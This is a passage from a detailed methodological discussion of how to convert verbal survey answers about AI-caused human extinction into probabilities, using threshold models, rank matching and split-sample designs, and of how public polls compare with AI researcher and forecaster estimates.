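| Very small risk | 15% | 5% | 0.1% |
| No risk | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Don't know | 15% | Left out | Left out |
| **Mean** | | **43%** | **24%** |
| **Median** | | **30%** | **5%** |

With the higher values, the mean is (17 × 95 + 20 × 60 + 26 × 30 + 15 × 5 + 7 × 0) ÷ 85, or about 43%. The divisor is 85 because only 85% of respondents gave an answer that can be converted. The same calculation with the lower values gives about 24%. The median respondent chose "moderate risk", so with either set of values, the median is the number the analyst gave that phrase.

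An analyst could make the higher result look more official by taking numbers from the British intelligence scale. If "significant risk" is given the midpoint of "likely" (62.5%), "moderate risk" the midpoint of "realistic possibility" (37.5%) and "very small risk" the midpoint of "remote" (5%), the mean is 46%. But the analyst would still have chosen to treat a "moderate risk" of extinction as a "realistic possibility".

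The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the poll's margin of error as 2.2 percentage points, which is far smaller than the 19-point gap between the two means.

Some values in the table affect the results much more than others. Raising the value for "moderate risk" by 10 points adds about three points to the mean and 10 to the median. Raising the value for "very small risk" from 0.1% to 5% adds less than one point to the mean and does not change the median. With the lower values, about three quarters of the mean comes from the 17% who answered "almost certain".

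Leaving out the people who didn't know assumes that their beliefs would resemble everyone else's. If they all thought extinction impossible, the means would fall to 37% and 21%. The median answer would still be "moderate risk", and would change to "significant risk" only if nearly all of them saw at least a significant risk.

### Using ranges instead of single numbers

An analyst who can't justify a single number for a phrase may still be able to justify a range. The easiest case is "almost certain", which averaged 94% in Kucharski's quiz and 92% in the compiled table, and is above 90% on both intelligence scales. If the people who chose it put the chance of extinction at 90% or more on average, the mean among everyone who answered is at least 17 × 90 ÷ 85 = 18%, even if all the others consider extinction impossible.

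For the other answers, the ranges have to be very wide. The next table uses generous limits for the average belief behind each one.

| Answer | Lowest average belief | Highest average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 90% | 100% |
| Significant risk | 1% | 80% |
| Moderate risk | 0.1% | 50% |
| Very small risk | 0% | 5% |
| No risk | 0% | 1% |

Taking all the lowest values gives a mean of about 18%, and taking all the highest gives about 55%. The median is much less certain because it depends entirely on what people meant by "moderate risk". If they all had the same number in mind, the median could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. The mean is more certain here because it also reflects the value of the extreme answer, which has the clearest meaning, even though statisticians often prefer the median because a few extreme answers can't distort it.

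Ranges can also put bounds on the share of people whose estimate is above a given probability. Suppose everyone who answered "almost certain" thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, and nobody who answered "moderate risk" or less does. The people who answered "significant risk" could be on either side of 50%. Then between 20% and 44% of those who gave an answer think AI will probably destroy humanity.

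All these limits depend on taking "almost certain" literally. Some people may have chosen the top option to express alarm, answered carelessly, or meant that AI certainly poses a danger. If half of the 17% really put the chance of extinction near zero, the minimum mean drops from 18% to 9%. The quiz can't rule this out, because it only tested how people read the phrase.

### What holds under any reasonable table

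A reasonable table must at least keep the answers in order, so that "significant risk" never gets a lower number than "moderate risk". Under any such table, the median answer among respondents who gave one is "moderate risk". If "almost certain" also means at least 90%, the mean is at least 18%, and it is higher than the median whenever "moderate risk" stands for less than about 39%. If "moderate risk" has the value *m*, the mean is lowest when "significant risk" also has the value *m*, "almost certain" is 90% and the two weakest answers are zero. That lowest mean is (17 × 90 + 46 × *m*) ÷ 85, which is greater than *m* as long as *m* is below about 39%.

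Some differences between groups also keep the same direction whichever table is used. According to The Blaze, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters said "almost certain", but 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, and 27% and 29% saw a moderate one. Harris voters were therefore at least as likely to choose each of the three most worried answers. Counting everyone else as zero, their mean is about six points higher than Trump voters' with the higher values and about two points higher with the lower ones.

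This reasoning assumes that both groups mean the same things by the same words. If Harris voters are more likely to call a 5% chance of catastrophe "significant", they could give more worried answers without holding more worried beliefs. The assumption is safer when a pollster asks similar samples the same question again. If the share choosing "almost certain" rises, the share choosing "significant risk" or higher also rises, and so on down the scale, then the mean rises under every table that assigns higher numbers to more worried answers.

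## Converting answers by fitting a distribution of beliefs

A fixed table gives everyone who answers "slightly likely" the same number, whatever the mix of beliefs among the respondents. An analyst can instead fit a distribution of beliefs to the survey results. She assumes a general shape for the distribution of beliefs about extinction, and the probabilities at which people switch from one answer to the next. She then looks for the distribution of that shape that would produce the published share of respondents giving each answer.

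### The threshold model

The usual version of this method works with log-odds instead of probabilities. If a person puts the chance of extinction at *p*, her log-odds are

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.9, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, whereas a bell curve drawn on the percentages themselves would put some people below 0%. They also stretch out the bottom of the scale, where many beliefs about extinction lie. The step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large in log-odds as the step from 1% to 9%.

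The threshold model assumes that people's log-odds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The median person has log-odds of *m*, and *s* measures how much people disagree. Thresholds divide the answer options, and everyone has the same ones. If *c*ₖ is the threshold at the top of option *k*, in log-odds, then

share choosing option *k* or a weaker one = F((*c*ₖ − *m*) / *s*)

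where F gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose the median person puts extinction at about 2%, so *m* is −3.88, and the spread *s* is 2.26. If people stop saying "not at all likely" at 5%, which is −2.94 in log-odds, the formula gives F(0.94 / 2.26) = F(0.41), so about 66% of this population would say "not at all likely".

### Why the shares alone are not enough

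An analyst with a published poll has to work in the other direction, because she knows the shares but not *m*, *s* or the thresholds. A scale with five options gives her four independent shares and has four thresholds, so with *m* and *s* she has six unknowns and four equations. Adding options doesn't help, because each one adds one share and one threshold.

If everyone's log-odds doubled and all the thresholds doubled too, a person who had put extinction at 5% would now put it at about 0.3%. But everyone would still be on the same side of every threshold, so nobody's answer would change. The two populations would give identical poll results, however many people the pollster interviewed.

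The analyst therefore needs two thresholds from another source. She can then solve for *m* and *s* and use any further shares to check whether the bell curve fits.

### An example with Rethink Priorities' shares

In Rethink Priorities' verbal survey of April 2023, 9% of Americans called extinction from AI within ten years at least "moderately likely". Two months later, Rethink Priorities reported that 66% had answered "not at all likely" in that survey, but it didn't say whether the question was about ten years or fifty.

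The 66% is more plausibly a ten-year figure, and the calculations below treat it as one. On the fifty-year question, 22% answered "moderately likely" or above. If the 66% belonged to that question, only 12% would have chosen "slightly likely", and thresholds of 5% and 30% would require a spread of 5.8. A sixth of Americans would then have to put the probability of extinction within fifty years below about one in 70,000, and another sixth would have to put it above 60%.

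If 66% are below the first threshold and 91% below the second, the matching points on the standard bell curve are 0.41 and 1.34. With thresholds of 5% and 30%, which are −2.94 and −0.85 in log-odds, the solution is

*s* = (−0.85 + 2.94) / (1.34 − 0.41) = 2.26

*m* = −2.94 − 0.41 × 2.26 = −3.88

A log-odds value of −3.88 is a probability of about 2%. The table shows the same calculation with lower and higher thresholds. All three pairs of thresholds are guesses, since no study appears to have measured where people switch between these answers when asked about extinction.

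| "Slightly likely" begins at | "Moderately likely" begins at | Spread *s* | Median belief | Mean belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 3.46 | 0.24% | 6% |
| 5% | 30% | 2.26 | 2.0% | 9% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.93 | 4.8% | 13% |

The highest median is twenty times the lowest, though all three rows match the same two shares exactly. Sampling error matters much less. In the middle row, the median would be 2.4% if the true share answering "not at all likely" were 64% instead of 66%, and 1.7% if it were 68%.

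The mean varies only by a factor of about two, because the people with the highest estimates contribute most of it, and in every row 9% of people are above a fairly high threshold. But the two shares don't determine how far above the threshold those people are. That distance comes from assuming a bell curve, so the mean depends on the assumed shape more than the median does.

The fifty-year question can be used to test the model without knowing any thresholds. Suppose a longer period raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount and leaves the thresholds unchanged. Then if the share answering "moderately likely" or above rises from 9% to 22%, the share answering "not at all likely" should fall from 66% to about 44%, whichever row of the table is right. If the actual fifty-year share is far from 44%, either the longer period changed the spread of beliefs, people used the words differently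 for the longer period, or the bell curve is the wrong shape.

### How economists find the missing thresholds

Economists have had the same problem with inflation for half a century. Many surveys ask households only whether they expect prices to rise, fall or stay about the same, but central banks want a rate. In *Inflation expectations*, Carlson and Parkin (1975) proposed a method of converting such answers into a rate. Sorić, Lolić and Mačkić call it the most commonly used method.

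This method assumes that expected price changes follow a bell curve, and that people answer "stay the same" if the change they expect is too small to matter to them. It also assumes that this range is symmetric around zero, so a household that answers "rise" when it expects prices to go up by more than 2% answers "fall" when it expects them to drop by more than 2%. This leaves one unknown threshold, *d*, instead of two.

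Suppose 60% of households say "rise", 30% "stay the same" and 10% "fall". Fitting the bell curve then gives an average expected price change of about 1.5 times *d*, which is 1.5% if *d* is one percentage point and 3% if *d* is two points. To set *d*, the analyst assumes that households are right on average over the long run and picks the value that makes average expected inflation equal average actual inflation.

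Neither assumption applies to extinction. On a balanced scale, the boundary between "probably won't happen" and "probably will happen" could set one threshold at about 50%. The second would have to come from a track record, but there are no past human extinctions against which to correct people's answers.

The assumptions fit the data poorly even for inflation. The University of Michigan's Survey of Consumers asks the same households for a verbal answer and a number, so economists can check the conversion. Lahiri and Zhao did this in *Quantifying survey expectations* (2015) and found strong evidence that thresholds change over time, differ between people and aren't symmetric. They also rejected the assumption that expectations are unbiased. An earlier version, *Quantifying Heterogeneous Survey Expectations*, used matched answers from 1979 to 2012.

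Lahiri and Zhao then built a model in which thresholds can differ between people, and its results came closer to the numbers the households had given. The results matched those numbers well once Lahiri and Zhao replaced the assumption of unbiased expectations with a calibration that changes over time. This is encouraging for the general approach, but they had decades of paired answers, and polls about AI catastrophe have nothing similar.

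Survey designers can avoid much of the problem by printing numerical boundaries in the answer options. In April 2004, Japan's Monthly Consumer Confidence Survey began asking households about prices a year ahead, using seven answer categories with partly known boundaries. According to *Measuring Inflation Expectations Using Interval‐Coded Data*, Carlson and Parkin's assumptions are unnecessary for such data. Analysts can estimate up to six parameters of the distribution each month, enough to compare the normal distribution with skewed ones. An AI poll with options such as "less than 0.1%", "0.1% to 1%" and "1% to 5%" would have the same advantage.

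### Matching by rank

An analyst who has no thresholds can try to estimate them from a second survey that asks similar people for percentages, without assuming that beliefs follow a bell curve. She ranks the respondents in each survey from least to most worried and assumes that people at the same relative position hold the same belief. If 66% of the first group say "not at all likely", the upper threshold for that answer is the percentage given by the person 66% of the way up the second ranking.

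Rethink Priorities' surveys seem well suited to fitting a distribution of beliefs. On 2 and 3 June 2023, the organisation asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15% among all American adults. The most common answer was about 1%, and about 13% of people would answer exactly zero.

The two samples were alike in important ways. The June survey used the same online pool as the April one, with attention checks and the same kind of statistical adjustment. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, add that the April respondents didn't know the survey was about AI until they opened it, so it was less likely to attract people with a special interest in AI. General attitudes had also barely changed. The share who worried at most a little about AI in their daily lives was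 72% in April and 68% in June.

Half of the June answers were at or below about 15%, so the answer at the 66th percentile must be at least that high. If both groups held the same beliefs, this match would make "not at all likely" cover everything from zero to 15% or more. Yet few people would call the chance of rolling a six with one die, about 17%, "not at all likely".

The June results also raise doubts about the bell curve. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution, and the probabilities have a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, then the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 2.1 and fewer than 5% of people put the probability below 0.5%. Even if all of those people typed zero, they would account for well under half of the zeros that Rethink Priorities estimated. A better model would treat people who rule out extinction as a separate group.

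That correction barely changes the median in the April example. If 13% of people rule out extinction and a bell curve describes the rest, thresholds of 5% and 30% give a median of 1.9% for the whole population, compared with 2.0% without the correction. The thresholds remain the main source of uncertainty.

### Why "not at all likely" seems to reach 15%

The June question covered about 77 years, while the April figures used in the match covered ten. Someone who thinks the risk is the same every year and totals 15% by 2100 would put it at about 10% over fifty years and about 2% over ten. "Not at all likely" is an unsurprising answer for a 2% chance. A 10% chance over fifty years also fits the April results, because 78% of people called extinction in that period "slightly likely" or less.

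A longer period could therefore explain the whole discrepancy, but only if people assume a roughly constant yearly risk, and some evidence suggests they don't. For the study *public opinion about existential risk*, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 395 Americans in July 2018 to type in the chance of human extinction from any cause. The medians were 1% for 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. At a constant yearly risk, 1% for 50 years would become only 2% for 100.

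We can't tell from the threshold model how much the period matters, because the result again depends on the thresholds. If the longer period moves everyone's log-odds equally, then with thresholds of 5% and 30%, the rise in "moderately likely" answers between the ten-year and fifty-year questions raises the median from 2% to about 7%. Extending that to 2100 at a constant yearly risk gives 11%, not far from the 15% people gave in June. With thresholds of 1% and 20%, the same steps give less than 3%, and most of the gap to 15% remains.

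The June respondents also rated a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who read it before giving a percentage may have inferred that experts consider the danger substantial, and raised their own figure. Levels of daily worry were similar in April and June, which is slight evidence against a large effect. But reading one sentence could easily change an estimate that a person has just made up without changing how often she worries. Nobody can measure the statement's effect from this survey, because Rethink Priorities didn't ask the probability question of a comparable group who hadn't seen the statement.

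There is much stronger evidence that asking for a number can also change the answer. In March 2023, the polling company Public First asked 2,052 Americans to estimate the risk that advanced AI would make humanity extinct within 100 years. The median was 1%, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, since updated). Three months later, Rethink Priorities found a median of 15% for a shorter period.

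Public First offered six options, and 1% was the third lowest. A respondent with no clear view who chose a middle option would have picked 1% or the next option up. In June, people gave their own percentage on a scale from 0 to 100, where the middle is 50%. Matching the April answers to Public First's results instead of the June results could put the upper limit of "not at all likely" as low as 1%.

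Other surveys show how much it matters which numbers respondents can choose from. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several surveys that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 about extinction within fifty years. He offered 18 options, six of them below 1%. He gave the same wording to two samples of more than 200 people each, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest difference. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up with members of the same sample, the institute showed people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead. The median fell to about one in 15 million. Both the examples and the use of odds could have contributed. An employee of the institute, replying to comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, wrote that the size of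 the effect had surprised the team.

Percentages also hide differences among the lowest beliefs. In 2018, when people typed in the chance of extinction within fifty years, 34% entered zero and 19% entered 1%, but only 5% entered anything in between. Many of those who entered zero may have rounded down from 0.2% or 0.01%. Some of the high answers are doubtful too, since people may type 50% when they have no idea.

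Numerical answers can still be informative. National surveys such as the US Health and Retirement Study have long asked people for the chances of future events, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note that such answers have some power to predict what happens. But people can draw on experience to judge many of the events in those surveys. In comments on the 2018 extinction survey, about 94 participants called it thought-provoking, and 49 volunteered that they rarely or never thought about the subject.

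Rethink Priorities warned that people who give probabilities may not understand exactly what those probabilities imply, and that the question and the answer options could strongly affect the results. So the June percentages aren't a fixed standard for measuring the April words. The period covered probably explains a good part of the discrepancy, because answers within the April survey varied strongly with it. The form of the question could explain as much or more. Until a survey separates the two effects, 15% shouldn't serve as the upper limit of "not at all likely".

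### When people have different thresholds

The threshold model gives everyone the same thresholds, but people who hold the same belief often choose different words. Suppose that thresholds also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation *t* in log-odds, and that a person's thresholds have nothing to do with her belief. The share at or below option *k* is then

F((*c*ₖ − *m*) / √(*s*² + *t*²))

where *c*ₖ is now the average threshold. The spread that an analyst works out from the shares is therefore a mixture of disagreement about AI and disagreement about words.

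In the April example, a fitted spread of 2.26 could come from a true spread of 2.0 in beliefs and 1.05 in thresholds. This variation in thresholds is modest. If the average person stops saying "not at all likely" at 5%, about two thirds of people would stop somewhere between 2% and 13%. Using a spread of 2.0 instead of 2.26 leaves the median belief at 2% but lowers the mean from about 9% to about 7%, because fewer people then hold extreme beliefs.

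The errors are worse when people's thresholds are correlated with their beliefs. If worried people start saying "slightly likely" at 2% and unworried people only at 10%, the poll will exaggerate the disagreement between them. The pollster can't detect this by adjusting the overall shares of answers, because that requires knowing something about how each person uses the words.

Calibration by person supplies that information. Each respondent answers the question about AI and also says what number she attaches to each answer option. In 2004, the psychologists Tzur Karelitz and David Budescu studied a closely related problem, how to translate one person's likelihood phrases into another's. In a poll, the analyst would instead translate everyone's phrases into numbers. If two people answer "slightly likely", and one takes it to mean 3% and the other 15%, the analyst would record 3% for the first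 and 15% for the second.

This removes the need for a shared table, but it still relies on a reading of the phrase to interpret the choice. A better approach is to describe events with known chances and ask each respondent which option she would choose for each event. If she picks "not at all likely" for a chance of 1 in 100 and "slightly likely" for 3 in 100, her threshold between the two options lies somewhere between 1% and 3%.

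The events used to calibrate a respondent's thresholds should be about as bad as extinction, or the thresholds may not apply to it. But if the pollster asks what chance of extinction she would call "slightly likely", she may name a figure that fits the answer she has just given. It would help to have a randomly chosen half of the respondents do the calibration before the AI question.

Calibration also takes time, and many polls last only a few minutes. A pollster could calibrate a random fifth of the sample and use those people to estimate the average thresholds and how much they vary. The pollster could then convert everyone else's answers with the formula above. This wouldn't account for each person's own thresholds, but it would supply the outside thresholds that the model needs.

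### A split-sample test

No published survey about AI catastrophe appears to have asked the same people for both a verbal answer and a separate percentage. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports the April and June results together, but the two surveys asked different questions of different samples.

Some surveys have combined words and numbers in a single answer, but this is no substitute. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes a 2013 survey by Randle and Eckersley of 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries. Its lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "no chance, almost no chance", while 2 in 10 was labelled "slight possibility". Someone who thought extinction was a slight possibility, at perhaps 1%, had to choose between the words and the number. In that survey, 24% put extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared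 with 13% of the people who typed their own percentages in 2018. The labels may have pushed some answers up, although the samples differed in other ways.

A pollster could test a conversion by randomly dividing one large sample into three groups:

| Group | Answers about extinction from AI |
|---|---|
| Words | Chooses from the verbal scale |
| Numbers | Gives a numerical estimate, with room for values far below 1% |
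| Both | Gives a verbal answer and a numerical estimate on separate pages, in random order |

Everyone would get the same event, the same period and the same earlier questions. Random assignment should give the first two groups nearly the same beliefs. Matching them by rank would then give thresholds that aren't distorted by differences in the period, earlier statements or kind of respondent. With 1,000 people in each group and a spread of beliefs like the one in the April example, the estimate of a true 5% threshold would usually fall between 4% and 6%. Rounded answers would make the estimate less precise.

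The third group's answers would show which numbers people mean by each phrase, including how much those numbers vary among people who choose "slightly likely". People in this group may try to make their second answer consistent with their first. The pollster can detect this by comparing their second answers with those of the group that gave only that kind of answer.

The numerical group should itself be split at random, because a conversion can only be as good as the numbers behind it. Half could type percentages, and half could give odds after seeing examples of rare events. If these halves again differed by a factor of thousands, no single set of thresholds would deserve much confidence. Another random group could answer on a scale that prints numerical ranges beside the words. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found, in an experiment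 with 1,202 people, that readers agreed better with a standard scale when they saw numbers, alone or with words, than when they saw only words. That result concerns reading, so the extra group would show whether it also holds when people choose an answer.

The pollster must then check the thresholds on answers that she didn't use to find them, because matching by rank always reproduces the data it started from. She could take thresholds from the question about ten years, apply them to the verbal answers about fifty years, and compare the predicted median with the numerical group's median for fifty years. Repeating the comparison for nuclear war and pandemics would show whether the same thresholds apply to verbal answers about other risks. She should decide in advance what counts as success, for example a predicted median within a factor of two of the actual one.

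## Comparing verbal polls with expert and forecaster estimates

Expert figures on AI catastrophe that look alike in the news often cover different events or periods, or depend on different assumptions. Even a perfect conversion of a poll's verbal answers can't correct for these differences.

### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Each researcher received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

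| Event in the 2023 question | Time limit | Assumption | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | None | None | 5% | 47% |
| The same | 100 years | None | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | None | None | 10% | 51% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | None | Machines that outdo people at every task will exist | 5% | 38% |

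The question about losing control has the highest median, although it covers only some of the ways AI could cause extinction. A consistent person couldn't give it a higher probability than the general question, but different people answered the two questions. Many also gave round numbers, so a four-point difference in the share answering 10% or more was enough to double the median. When 47% give such an answer, the median drops to the next common answer, 5%, and when 51% do, it is 10%.

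Something similar happened in the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median on the general question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more. The share answering 10% or more had been about 47% in 2023, so opinion moved much less than the doubled median suggests.

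Answers can also change without moving the median. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%.

The December 2024 figures are the best recent ones for AI researchers, but only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited responded, compared with 15% in 2023. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals it draws on.

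### Were the questions alarmist?

Some AI researchers objected to the 2023 survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task. He declined to take part after reading them. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey didn't say how AI would cause extinction. The article adds that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

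Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. She has since answered many of the criticisms in detail. She points out in *FAQ* that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction.

The results also counter part of the objection. Only the question about extremely bad outcomes included the assumption that Dietterich disliked, and it had the lowest share of worried answers. The question that specified loss of control as the cause of the disaster had the highest. This casts doubt on the researchers' consistency and supports Dietterich's further complaint that most of them weren't doing a careful risk analysis. Grace agrees that the answers are rough guesses. They can still be compared with the public's answers, provided they reflect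 what researchers believe.

The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. So although people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, this doesn't seem to explain the overall median. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also complained that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The subgroup result doesn't resolve this, because AI Impacts didn't draw on those conferences for its invitations, and their authors might have answered differently.

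Another worry is that researchers say 5% when they mean something tiny. Grace replies that someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. This is convincing for people who are only rounding, but less so for those who have no number in mind until asked, since the public gave far lower answers when the Forecasting Research Institute provided examples of rare events and asked for odds. Grace also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. But worried people may be more likely to think about the subject in the first place, so only an experiment with researchers could settle the point.

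### Forecasts from spring 2026

More recent numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years.

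Panel members answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
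| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The text of the institute's summary doesn't give the superforecasters' or the public's medians for this question, so it doesn't show which group is most worried about a catastrophe of this size.

An expert's overall estimate for 2100 is an average of the 2% and 10% figures, weighted by how likely the expert thinks the slow and rapid worlds are. An expert who agrees with both figures and gives the rapid world a 25% chance and the slow one 75% would estimate 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The true weight on the rapid world is probably lower than 25%. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute defined that as AI that outdoes all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical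 occupation, which is less than the rapid world requires by 2030.

The panel's definition of catastrophe also differs from extinction. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 20% by 2100 and the chance of extinction at 6%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If the same ratio held for AI, the panel's 2% and 10% would correspond to extinction risks of 0.6% and 3%. These figures may be too low, because an AI that was trying to get rid of people might kill more than a tenth of them.

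### Four checks before a comparison

An analyst should check that the poll and the expert estimate cover the same event, time horizon and condition, and that both figures are the same kind of statistic.

The word "catastrophe" can refer to very different events. *New paper* summarises a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Those outcomes could include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or other harms. The panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even if AI progress is rapid. The two results don't conflict, because the panel's definition of catastrophe requires hundreds of times as many deaths.

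The researchers' "extinction" figure also includes permanent disempowerment. Grace says it isn't clear how much of the probability is for each outcome, and she sees some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. A poll that asks only about extinction therefore covers a narrower event.

Journalists often omit time horizons and conditions when they quote individuals' estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's number is higher than Hubinger's, but he isn't necessarily more worried, because a steady 10% risk per decade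 comes to about 65% over a century.

The Forecasting Research Institute once presented a predicted share of people as the probability of an event. It had asked members of its panel to predict how other members would answer. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

A smaller slip in wording can also matter when many people give the same round number. Grace and colleagues describe their figures as the share of researchers who gave "at least" 10% in one place, and as the share who gave "greater than" 10% in another. "At least" must be right, because the median on the question about losing control was exactly 10%, and 51% of researchers can't be above the median.

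If no expert figure passes these checks, an estimate from a language model is not a substitute. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered AI Impacts' general question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among researchers. The paper warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published expert polls.

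### Asking both groups for the same percentage

The cleanest comparison asks every group the same percentage question, so that nobody has to convert words into numbers. The 2026 panel asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

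On this question, the public was the least worried group. But an event that kills 50 people is closer in scale to a bad industrial accident than to human extinction, so someone can think a fatal failure of AI software is nearly certain by 2050 and still consider extinction almost impossible.

The superforecasters gave the highest estimate of the three groups for the smaller event, but in the 2022 tournament their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was only 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. The superforecasters may not have been the same people in both years, and much happened in between. Still, how the groups rank on a modest disaster is a poor guide to how they rank on extinction.

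The public may also have answered 35% because it expects less progress in AI. Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. A person who thinks AI will remain a minor technology has little reason to expect it to cause $100 billion in damage. If she came to expect rapid progress, she might be more frightened than the experts.

A question about extinction itself would allow a better comparison. In the 2022 tournament, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts'. But the experts and superforecasters had spent months on the tournament, unlike the public. The public's estimates also depended on the answer format, and were much lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. A fair test would give every group the same information and randomly vary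 the answer format within each group.

The same number may also mean different things to different people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people would hear it like a 10% chance that their plane will crash. Asking everyone for a percentage avoids having to convert words into numbers, but researchers and voters may still think about their numbers differently.

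### Asking both groups the same verbal question

Two groups' verbal answers can also be compared directly if both groups choose from the same options. Portfolio reports that in 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts but 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Both figures are shares of people, so comparing them doesn't require a table for converting words into probabilities.

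The public was the more pessimistic group in Pew's survey but the least worried about the event that would kill 50 people. These results can both be true because a person may expect AI to take jobs and spread false information without expecting it to cause any single disaster that meets the panel's definition. For the same reason, Pew's result doesn't show which group is more worried about extinction.

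Experts and voters can use words differently even when they answer the same question. If experts call a 20% chance "unlikely" and voters call it "somewhat likely", the two groups will give different answers even when they hold the same beliefs. A pollster could check for this by asking some people in each group what probability they mean by each phrase.

Polls of experts and the public are hard to compare when their questions are similar but not identical. In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The next year, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilization. The higher figure for the public may partly reflect the wording, since "threaten" is much weaker than "cause" and the Reuters/Ipsos question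 didn't mention nuclear war.

Questions about concern have the same problem. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 46% of researchers said that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% said the same of AI causing a catastrophe. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The researchers judged how much concern a scenario deserved over the next thirty years, while the Americans described their own concern. "Somewhat concerned" is also easier to agree to than "substantial concern".

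### Comparing shares above a stated probability

A third approach is to choose a probability, such as 10%, and compare the share of each group that answers at or above it. This share is the same whether someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible enters 0% or 0.001%, a choice that can affect a median, and a few very high answers can't pull it up as they would a mean.

Two surveys from 2023 come close to allowing this comparison. In June, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, so at least half answered 15% or more. In October, 41% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years. The broader event, longer period and lower cut-off should all have raised the researchers' share, but it was still lower, which suggests that the public was more worried.

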